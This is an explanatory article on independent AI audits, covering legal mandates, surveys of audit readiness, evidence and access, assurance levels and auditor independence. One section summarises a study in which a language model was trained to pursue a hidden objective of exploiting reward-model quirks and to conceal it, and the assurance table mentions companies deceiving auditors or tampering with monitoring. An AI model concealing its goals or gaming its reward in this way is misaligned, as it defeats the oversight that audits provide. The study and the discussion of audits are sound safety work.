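# Independent AI audits: the evidence an auditor needs and what can be produced by a deadline

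## What an independent AI audit is and why the deadline matters

In an independent AI audit, a party with no stake in the result examines an AI system, or the organisation running it, against stated criteria. The practice borrows from financial auditing, in which an outside accountant checks a company's books and signs an opinion for people who will never see the books. An AI auditor examines approvals, test results, logs and the system's outputs instead, but the purpose is much the same. People outside the organisation want to know whether it controls its AI the way it says it does, and they need more than the organisation's own word.

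Demand for these audits grew quickly in 2026. In July, Illinois became the first US state to require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. In September, six AI companies made a similar but looser promise to the White House. Companies that only use AI, for example to sort job applications, face a related problem, and the time frame often cited for them is 90 days. That figure comes from a survey in which the accounting and consulting firm Grant Thornton asked executives whether they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance (the policies, roles and checks by which an organisation manages its AI) within 90 days. Most were not strongly confident that they could.

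### The parts of an audit

An audit starts from a claim. For example, a hypothetical company that screens job applicants with AI might state on its website that a recruiter reviews every application the system recommends rejecting. The auditor needs criteria against which to judge the evidence, which can be a law, standard, policy or published claim. The website's statement can itself serve as a criterion, but a poor one until someone settles what "reviews" means, including whether it counts if the recruiter clicks "confirm" without opening the application. The evidence could include the log of who opened which application and when. The auditor must be independent, so that nothing they earn depends on what they conclude. At the end, they produce an opinion, which is a signed conclusion on whether the evidence meets the criteria.

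A weakness in the evidence, the auditor's independence or the criteria undermines the other two. Excellent evidence is worth less if the auditor designed the controls being examined. Even an impeccable auditor can truthfully report that a company met criteria so loose that nothing could have breached them.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* illustrates all the parts. It applies to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The act defines these as foreseeable risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The framework is the claim, and the criteria are the act's own requirements,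 which include that the developer comply with its framework.

So the developer writes part of the standard by which the auditor will judge it. The act lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including the security of unreleased models and the risks of using a model inside the company. But it mostly lets the developer decide how demanding to be on each, so a company that promises little can comply more easily.

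The act gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published, but the developer may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor's report must give an opinion on whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, assess the internal controls in detail, describe the method and the information reviewed, disclose conflicts of interest, and carry the lead auditor's signature.

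### Evaluations, red-team exercises, certificates and internal reviews

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" to cover outsiders assessing, evaluating, auditing or verifying a model or system. A company can truthfully announce "independent testing" after any of these, which is one reason to distinguish between them.

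A model evaluation scores what a model can do, or how it behaves, on a set of tasks. The score may be informative about the model, but it doesn't show whether anyone at the company looked at it before release, or had the authority to delay the release if it was bad. It is also "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessors want to measure, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit.

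In a red-team exercise, people try to make a system misbehave. If they succeed, they have shown that the failure is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary use. If they don't succeed, that may only mean they ran out of time or ideas. An auditor can use the results of either kind of test as evidence, but an audit also needs criteria and an opinion, which neither test provides.

A certificate states that a system or an organisation has met a named standard. It is often based on an audit, but the customer may see only the certificate, not the list of problems the audit found. Some products combine an audit with a certificate. In an opinion piece on the White House accord, Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and a body called AIUC. It pairs SOC 2, an established type of examination of a company's controls,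 with a certification for AI agents that includes quarterly technical tests.

An internal review can be more thorough than any of these, because staff know where the problems are, but outsiders still have to trust the company. The White House accord separates internal review from external audit. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it asks for controls on frontier models, an internal team to check that those controls operate as intended, an independent "external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether they work, and a board committee to receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

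The phrase "auditor or evaluator" could cover many kinds of assessor. Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Technical evaluators understand model behaviour and methods of attack, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance, controls and supporting evidence. Desai argues that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would presumably gain from stricter qualifications, but the argument still seems right. Someone skilled at attacking models may not know how to verify that a committee approved one, and an accountant who can verify the approval may not know what questions the committee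 should have asked.

### What the auditor tests, and how sure the opinion can be

A control is a step meant to prevent or catch a failure, such as an approval, a test, a human review or an alert. Outcome evidence is a measurement of the system's outputs and what followed from them. At the screening company, the recruiter's review is a control, and the share of qualified applicants the company still rejected is an outcome. Even a conscientious recruiter may share the system's bias, so good controls don't guarantee good outcomes. Nor do good outcomes prove that the controls work, because nothing may have gone wrong yet. New York City's bias-audit law for hiring tools is about outcomes, while the Illinois act and the White House accord are mostly about controls.

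Auditors assess a control's design effectiveness and operating effectiveness separately. Design effectiveness means that the control would work if people carried it out as described. For example, a rule that recruiters review rejections a week after applicants have received them fails on design, even if everyone follows it. Operating effectiveness means that people did carry out the control as described throughout a given period, so a well-designed review fails on operation if the recruiters stopped doing it in August because they were busy.

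An auditor can often judge a design from a document, a conversation and a demonstration, but judging operation takes records from across the audit period. The audit period is the span of past activity that the auditor's opinion covers, not the time allowed for the audit. An auditor with 90 days to work might be giving an opinion on the six months before the work began. If the company kept no record of its reviews during those months, it can't honestly produce one now. It can start keeping records on the first day of the audit, but then the opinion will cover only a few weeks.

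Auditors distinguish two levels of assurance, which is the degree of confidence their conclusion is meant to give. For limited assurance, the auditor of the screening company might interview recruiters, look over the monthly totals and report that nothing suggested the reviews had not taken place. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would check a selection of applications against the log and state an opinion that the reviews did take place. Reasonable assurance needs more evidence but still falls short of certainty.

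The Illinois act specifies neither level. It calls for audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and a description of whether the developer substantially complied. Readers of the first Illinois reports will therefore need to read the method section before deciding how much to rely on the conclusion.

AI audits also pose a difficulty that is less familiar to financial auditors. The law firm Cooley, comparing AI audits with the financial, cybersecurity and privacy audits its clients already undergo, writes that AI audits require organisations to substantiate judgments about model safety and catastrophic risk, and to show that their measures against those risks are effective. An auditor can check the minutes to see whether a release committee met and voted, but it is much harder to establish by sampling whether the committee was right to vote yes. Some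 of the disagreement over what AI audits can achieve probably arises because people have different questions in mind.

### Where the 90 days come from

Grant Thornton surveyed 950 senior business leaders in the United States between 23 February and 18 March 2026. According to its *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026), 78% lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent AI governance audit within 90 days. Confidence was much higher in organisations that had got further with AI. None of the 28 respondents whose organisations were in "early AI exploration" was very confident of passing, compared with 7% of those whose companies were still piloting AI and 74% of those whose companies had fully integrated it.

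The survey measures confidence, and the 78% presumably includes people who were fairly but not strongly confident. Grant Thornton nevertheless introduces the figure by writing that organisations deploying AI "can't show how decisions are made", though respondents did not have to produce any evidence. Later in the report, it uses the gap between 7% and 74% to claim that fully integrated organisations are "10 times more likely to pass" an audit, but no organisation was audited for the survey.

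The report also uses the word "audit" without specifying criteria, an audit period or a level of assurance. One executive may have pictured a consultant reading the AI policy, and another a test of several hundred decisions. "Within 90 days" could mean that the auditor arrives in 90 days' time, or that the auditor arrives tomorrow and signs on day 90. An organisation could be comfortable with only one of these. The second reading is the more useful yardstick because it includes the time the audit itself takes.

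Grant Thornton acknowledges some of these limits in the notes to its press release. It says that the answers are self-reported perceptions, that the correlations are not evidence of causation, and that references to an audit "are used in a conceptual sense only". These caveats should be reported as widely as the 78% figure.

The make-up of the sample also limits how well the percentages describe American business. The sample contained 390 people from operations, 313 from finance, 234 from IT and 13 chief executives or managing partners. The breakdown has no category for legal, compliance or internal audit, whose staff would probably handle most of an auditor's requests. Grant Thornton took 100 respondents from each of nine industries and 50 from banking, so leaders of private equity funds have as much weight in the results as all of manufacturing.

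The survey can't separate two explanations for the jump from 7% to 74%. The jump could be real, because companies that run AI throughout their operations may have had to build approvals and logs to get there. It could also reflect generous answers. The same person rated both how integrated the company's AI was and how well the company would do in an audit, and someone inclined to think well of their employer will tend to rate both highly.

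Grant Thornton also stands to benefit from a survey that finds most companies unready for an audit, because it sells services that help them get ready, though this doesn't make the numbers wrong. The findings were presented by the managing partner for advisory services at Grant Thornton Advisors LLC, which offers tax and advisory services and is not a licensed accounting firm. Its sister firm, Grant Thornton LLP, is licensed and provides audit and assurance services.

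Schellman, the firm that Desai runs, got what looks like the opposite result a few months later. In its survey of 525 US professionals involved in AI governance, 74% believed their enterprise was ready for an AI audit, while only 27% described their governance programme as fully mature (Mitchell, 2026, *Schellman finds AI governance gap amid regulatory pressure*). The result probably differs from Grant Thornton's partly because "ready" is a lower bar than "very confident". It may also differ because of whom each firm asked, since people who run AI governance know more about it and have more reason to speak well of it.

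Schellman's other figures allow a rough check on that optimism. Only 57% of respondents said their organisation had a formal AI governance policy, and 44% had procedures for responding to AI incidents. If all these percentages refer to the same 525 people, at least 17% considered their organisation ready for an audit even though it had no formal policy, and at least 30% considered it ready even though it had no incident procedures. This is better evidence of overconfidence than the headline comparison, because whether an organisation has a policy is less subjective than whether it is "fully mature".

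The caution about Grant Thornton also applies to Schellman, which sells AI assurance and relies on self-reported figures. One firm found too little confidence and the other found too much, yet both findings are reasons to buy the same kind of service, which is a little suspicious. Together, the surveys are decent evidence that organisations don't know what they would need for an AI audit, but they don't reliably show how many would pass.

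### Who has ordered or promised audits, and by when

Governments and companies have set dates for some audits. The firmest dates are in Illinois, where the bill passed the state senate by 52 votes to 5 and the house by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin a year later. (Cooley gives 2028 as the effective date of the whole law, but LegiScan also gives 2027.) A developer that skips the audit risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for any later one.

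The Illinois act also contains a 90-day period, unrelated to Grant Thornton's. A company that first qualifies as a large frontier developer after the law's audit duty has begun gets 90 days before the duty applies to it. It must then retain an auditor "annually" and publish a redacted copy of the audit report, with a summary, within 30 days of receiving the report. The act sets no time limit between hiring the auditor and receiving the report.

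The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia signed it, as did Elon Musk for xAI (the later commitments list SpaceX). President Trump called it "morally binding", but the government announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed some. Each company is to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to a White House statement quoted by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The accord itself called for assessing whether the company's controls work, which is a different job from monitoring a model's safety, and it isn't clear which the auditors will do.

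The order of the dates is also odd. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the internal team, the auditor and a roadmap for technical controls as due by 31 December, and minimum internal standards for those controls as due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance by that same date. A company may therefore hire its auditor a month before it has the standards that would serve as criteria, and its board may review compliance with controls adopted the same day. An auditor could then comment on the design of the controls but would have almost no operation to test.

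The European Union's AI Act requires certain high-risk systems to undergo a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before they go on the market. Hiring systems are in the high-risk group, but their providers may carry out the assessment themselves, so it needn't involve an independent auditor. The Act's 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Cooley also points to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms, and to Vietnam's AI law, which ties audits and independent testing of high-risk systems to deployment and any significant change afterwards.

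| Measure | What it asks for | Date | What the date governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | Yearly independent audit of large frontier developers | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later | When the duty to retain an auditor begins |
| Illinois act | Publication of the redacted audit report and a summary | 30 days after the developer receives the report | Publication only |
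| White House accord (voluntary) | Outside auditor or evaluator of frontier-model controls | 31 December 2026 | Hiring the auditor |
| EU AI Act, hiring systems | Conformity assessment, which the provider may do itself | 2 August 2026 in the 2024 text; postponement to 2 December 2027 at the latest proposed in November 2025 | When the duty begins |

Several state bills address who should assess AI developers. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have had the state designate private bodies to certify developers, and AB 1405, also from 2025, proposed a state register of AI auditors. Virginia's HB 797 also concerns outside assessment. Cooley counts Illinois as the first state to require yearly audits of frontier developers, so none of these bills had created that requirement before Illinois acted.

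Illinois sets how often audits must happen, and the accord sets a date for hiring auditors, but neither sets a deadline for finishing an audit, a point Stan makes about the accord. The yearly cycle in Illinois puts some pressure on auditors to finish, because an audit that took more than twelve months would run into the next one, but a developer whose auditor is slow just publishes later.

Grant Thornton's hypothetical is therefore stricter about time than either of the actual commitments, but vaguer about nearly everything else. With a fixed end date, the auditor can't wait for late evidence and has to examine less, offer a lower level of assurance, or state in the opinion that some of the evidence never arrived.

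## Agreeing scope, access and independence before the work begins

"Is the AI governed?" is too vague a question for an auditor to answer from evidence. Before the work starts, the auditor and the organisation need to agree on narrower claims to test, what the auditor will get to see, and terms that leave the auditor free to report bad news. If they put this off, they will spend part of the 90 days negotiating.

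### From a vague question to a testable claim

A robust system keeps working acceptably when conditions change. According to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026), a claim about robustness can be audited only if it specifies the system or component, the behaviour, the conditions, and an acceptance criterion (the result that counts as good enough). For example, the claim might be that an image classifier keeps a stated minimum accuracy when the images contain a stated amount of noise. If the classifier passes, the auditor has still learned little about how it performs on images taken in fog.

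A claim about governance needs the same parts, plus an audit period. The two sides also need to agree on a cut-off date for evidence, after which the auditor accepts no more material and writes up what it has received.

It helps if the claim has a yes-or-no answer. *Independent Evaluations*, from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, reports one commenter's view that AI audits should stay close to yes-no questions if auditors could be liable for false assurance, as they are in finance. An auditor can answer yes or no when asked whether a recruiter opened an application before the rejection went out, but not when asked whether a release committee voted wisely.

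Suppose the hypothetical company from the previous section is an employer that receives 60,000 job applications a year. Its screening tool sends each application to a language model run by an outside vendor and returns a recommendation to advance or reject the applicant. A recruiter must review every rejection before the employer sends it. The audit period runs from 1 September to 28 February, so if applications arrive evenly, about 30,000 fall within it. The auditor starts on 1 March and must deliver the report by 30 May, 90 days later. The auditor and the employer agree on an evidence cut-off of 15 May, which leaves 15 days for the auditor to write the opinion and for the employer to correct factual errors. The employer asks for reasonable assurance, the more demanding of the two levels.

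The employer makes four claims about the audit period:

| Claim | Criterion | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Review.** A recruiter opened every application that the tool recommended rejecting, and recorded a decision, before the employer sent the rejection. | The employer's hiring policy and the statement on its website | A rejection that went out first, or one with no record that a recruiter opened the application |
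| **Changes.** A named manager approved every change to the model version, its instructions or the rejection threshold before the change went live. | The employer's AI policy | A change with no approval, or with an approval dated afterwards |
| **Outcomes.** For each sex and racial group, the share of applicants whom the tool recommended advancing was at least four-fifths of the share in the highest group. | A rule of thumb that US employment regulators have long used | A lower ratio for any group large enough to measure |
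| **Tracing.** For any rejection, the employer can show the application, the version of the tool, its recommendation and the recruiter's decision. | The employer's record-keeping policy | A missing record, or records that nobody can link |

The wording of the review claim prevents a possible dispute in May about what counts as a review. A recruiter who opens an application for three seconds has reviewed it, but one who clicks "confirm" without opening it has not. The auditor therefore won't be able to report that the reviews were careful. Readers of the final report should notice that the employer could have agreed to a stricter claim but didn't.

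Making a claim testable usually means narrowing it, and it can become too narrow to be of much use. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), gives the example of New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much. CDT warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. Earlier, CDT (2025) advised fitting the scope to defined goals without sacrificing broader inquiry for specificity, and disclosing the methods, the assumptions and the version of the system examined.

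*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole company by a part of it. An auditor can examine only the best-behaved of a company's systems, or a test set-up that differs from the one customers use. Components that are safe separately can combine into an unsafe system. A company can also guard its public product well while leaving the model itself easy to steal.

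The paper is about frontier developers, but the employer's auditor could make much the same mistakes. The tool in scope might be fine while the graduate-recruitment team uses a different one, or somebody might have changed the rejection threshold in November. So it's worth asking about tools outside the scope, if only to list them in the report as unexamined.

### The first evidence request

The auditor should send the first request before 1 March, because the employer will need time to find out who holds what. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers prototype tools for outside assessors, including a matrix that shows who is responsible for what at each stage of an AI system's life and interview questions for each of those people. Filling in the matrix early is useful because a stage with no responsible person may well have no records either.

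The first request to the employer could ask for:

- every application received in the audit period, with its date, the tool's recommendation, the final decision and the time at which any rejection went out
- the log of which recruiter opened which application, and when
- every model version, set of instructions and rejection threshold in use since 1 September, with the dates of changes and the approvals
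- the hiring, AI and record-keeping policies in force during the audit period, including versions that the employer has since replaced
- the vendor contract, the vendor's notices of model changes, and any test results it has shared
- applicants' sex and race, where they volunteered this information
- complaints, appeals and incidents involving the screening tool
- a list of every other AI tool the employer uses in hiring
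- the name of the person responsible for each step, and when that person is available for interview.

The answer "We don't keep that" is more useful to an auditor in the first week of March than in the second week of May, when there is little anyone can do about it.

The vendor is likely to cause the most trouble, because the employer can't hand over records it doesn't hold. If its contract gives it no right to pass the vendor's documents to an auditor, 1 March is late to start asking for one. This problem is easy to overlook. Owotogbe and colleagues drew 43 requirements for audit frameworks from 74 publications and then asked 128 practitioners about them. The practitioners supported all 43, and the one requirement they added concerned components that outside suppliers control. (The researchers have not yet tested the list in real audits.)

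### What each kind of access can support

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access:

- With **black-box** access, the auditor sends inputs to the system and reads the outputs.
- With **white-box** access, the auditor can examine everything inside the model: its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes for a given input). The auditor can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further to see what emerges.
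- **Grey-box** access covers anything in between, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers.
- With **outside-the-box** access, the auditor sees information about how the organisation built and uses the system, including code, documents, data and internal test results.

Interviews with staff fit most naturally into the last group, and Brundage and colleagues include them in the access that auditors should have.

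In a black-box test at the employer, the auditor might submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name. If the tool treats the two differently often enough, the auditor has found something important without seeing how the tool works. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum necessary for an audit. It points out that the auditor can try situations that have not yet arisen and repeat the same test after the developer changes the model. It also argues that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice.

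Casper and colleagues are more doubtful about audits that rely on queries. A language model accepts so many possible inputs that an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of them, so the results depend heavily on which ones the auditor thinks of. The auditor also can't use queries to separate the model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it. A developer who knows the tests can tune the system to pass them, and a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased. The guarantee seems to hold only if the auditor queries the live system and the system handles those queries like anyone else's.

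A query in March tests the employer's tool only as it is in March. If the vendor replaced the model in January, queries to the new version cannot show how the old one treated applicants in September. The auditor could ask the vendor to make the old version available again. Otherwise, the evidence for the autumn has to come from the employer's records of what the tool recommended, which are outside-the-box evidence.

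The claims about review, changes and tracing depend on records and interviews, and knowing the model's weights wouldn't show whether a recruiter opened an application. White-box access would matter more if the outcomes claim failed and someone needed to know why. The employer can't grant it because it only rents the model, which is a common situation. A table of access types in *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) lists white-box access as available to companies auditing themselves and possibly to auditors they engage. The same paper reports that outsiders with only black-box access have produced useful findings, especially when they also looked at how people used the system, and that such audits can build pressure for greater access.

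Low access also makes findings easier to dispute. *Access Denied* (2025) attributes much of the argument over the methods of published audits to auditors having too little access. A company can always object that the auditor tested the wrong inputs, and an auditor who has seen only outputs may find that objection hard to answer.

Companies' main argument for withholding access is that secrets might leak. In 2021 Google went further and told EU lawmakers that there would always be better methods than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated and propose ways to reduce the risk of leaks. An auditor could test a model's internals through an interface that prevents copying, work in a secure room, or accept legal penalties for disclosure. These precautions seem reasonable for a frontier model worth billions, but more than the employer needs to protect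 a log of recruiters' clicks.

Access also includes time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) separates access to the model, information about it and the time allowed, and proposes three levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. It reports that outside evaluators often get days rather than weeks and are given information they can't verify.

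### An experiment on finding a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran an unusually direct test of what auditors can find. They gave a language model an objective that it would not reveal and asked teams of researchers to work out what was wrong with it.

The objective concerned reward models, the automated systems that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing quirks that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these quirks, and found that it also exploited others that appeared only in the documents. It had apparently learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

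Four teams then investigated the model for up to three days, without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model, had no training data, and did not find the objective. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, trying to provoke revealing behaviour, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret.

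The result supports Casper and colleagues, but only one team had low access, and its failure could have been bad luck. That team also lacked both the weights and the data, so we can't tell which mattered more. I expect the data mattered a great deal, since the training documents described the quirks openly. A real developer whose model had learned a bad objective by accident might have no such documents.

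Three days was enough to diagnose one model that the researchers had deliberately altered. The employer's auditor has 90 days to decide whether an organisation followed its own procedures for six months, which the teams did not have to do.

### AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit report need to know how much access and time the auditors had. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them, check more for themselves, and consider the possibility that the company is lying.

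| Level | Duration | Typical access | Confidence | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a small number of months | Queries to several versions of a model, an overview of its safeguards, some internal information, written statements from the company | Some confidence that the system has no glaring problems | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
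| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of logs, detailed safety documents, decision records, interviews across several departments | Moderate confidence, based mainly on direct evidence | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The conclusion is highly likely to be true | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
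| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independently chosen teams, logs that reveal tampering, inspections at short notice | The conclusion should hold even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they describe as very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice, thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-year, and judged AAL-4 not yet feasible. Some of the paper's many authors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI, so they have a professional interest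 in more audits taking place.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an AAL-1 engagement, the lowest level on the scale, would not qualify as an audit under some other industries' standards. They include it because it still provides better evidence than a company's self-assessment.

The employer's audit doesn't fit neatly into one level. Its auditor will examine logs, approvals and staff accounts directly, roughly as in AAL-2, but will probably have only black-box access to the vendor's model, as in AAL-1. Stating what access the auditor had for each of the four claims would be more informative than giving the whole audit a single label.

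### The choices that make an auditor independent

An auditor with excellent access may still be reluctant to use it. The White House accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, so the companies that signed it have had to decide for themselves what independence involves. The best-documented attempt so far is Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that in October six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with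 colleagues.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable, but some of the relevant information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows this information to evaluators, who publish evidence and conclusions about the risks. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. It has compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks.

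Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether this approach will create meaningful oversight. A month before Anthropic published the terms, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it would not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The banking comparison is weak on this last point, since a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

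#### Who pays, and who can end the arrangement

Anthropic doesn't pay METR, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. METR's money comes from individuals, charities and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. This removes a common conflict of interest, because many assessors are small organisations that can easily become dependent on the companies they assess, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that companies also choose their assessors, and proposes a body that would accredit and fund assessors. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay, but only from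 AAL-3 upwards.

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access. If METR's work requires Anthropic's permission, METR has a reason to avoid annoying Anthropic. Some organisations are less dependent. In the comments on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, writes that losing official relationships with developers would be unfortunate for Redwood but would not threaten its existence.

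Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, so it presumably has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with AI developers. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

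#### Who picks the scope, and who may redact

An organisation that sets the scope of its own audit can keep the auditor away from a problem without lying. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and criteria, and to adjust the scope if they find something worrying, whereas many companies would prefer them to validate an approach the company has already chosen.

Redactions at the end of an audit can do similar damage. Anthropic's terms don't let it veto METR's publications, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that they agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR is allowed to say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

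These terms soon mattered in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the confidential details could help rival developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers can't check how METR reasoned from the evidence to its conclusions, so they have to trust its judgement. They at least know this because METR had the right to disclose the redactions.

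There is some evidence that METR will disagree with Anthropic in public rather than simply endorse what it is shown. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The disagreement was fairly mild, though, and it is hard to know what METR would do with a finding that might end its arrangement with Anthropic.

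#### Whether the auditor helped design the controls

Desai gives the example of a firm that helps to design a developer's controls and later issues a favourable report on them. Even if the report is right, the firm was assessing its own work. This can happen without bad intent, because outside specialists often do more than one job. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that developers sometimes bring in third parties to add expertise or capacity during busy periods of testing, and that this work is less about judging safety claims. A developer could reasonably want that help, but it should then use a different firm for the audit.

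Auditors' past and future jobs can also affect their independence. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published minimum conditions for independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the employment check in these conditions misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman also criticises the conditions' treatment of family and friends, and of donors with stakes in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction.

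Cooling-off periods would do less to address friendships. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants are much stricter, and that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted. I think the criticism is fair, though it may be hard to find people who understand frontier models and have no friends who build them.

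#### Whether staff can speak freely

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had broken policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this account in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). One says he was told the reason was how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. Another believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

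Employees who are unsure what they may disclose will probably say less, and the auditor won't know what they left out. A promise of access to employees is therefore more useful if the company also puts in writing what employees may share.

#### The employer's terms

The employer will pay its auditor, because nobody else is likely to, but it can settle most other questions about independence in the engagement letter, their contract. The board's audit committee appoints the auditor and agrees a fee that does not depend on the findings. The recruitment department has no say in the appointment or the fee. The auditor has never advised the employer or the vendor on the screening tool, and its team members agree not to take a job with either for a year after the report.

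The auditor may add to the scope if it finds a problem. The employer may remove applicants' personal details and the vendor's trade secrets before publication, but the auditor may describe what the employer removed and state whether its opinion depends on that material. Recruiters may speak to the auditor without a manager present, and the employer promises in writing not to punish them for what they say about how they actually review applications.

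## Evidence that controls exist and were followed

When the employer's auditor starts work on 1 March, they will probably receive the policies first, because those are the easiest to send. Policies show what managers wanted to happen, but the auditor's opinion will be about what recruiters, engineers and managers did between September and February. Most of the evidence for that is in logs, tickets and emails.

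The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, sets out a sensible order of work in its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026). To check whether a developer builds its models securely, the auditor interviews the people in charge, reads the policy, confirms that the list of models is complete, and then inspects the records for a sample of those models. The same order works for most controls.

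### From the inventory to the fix

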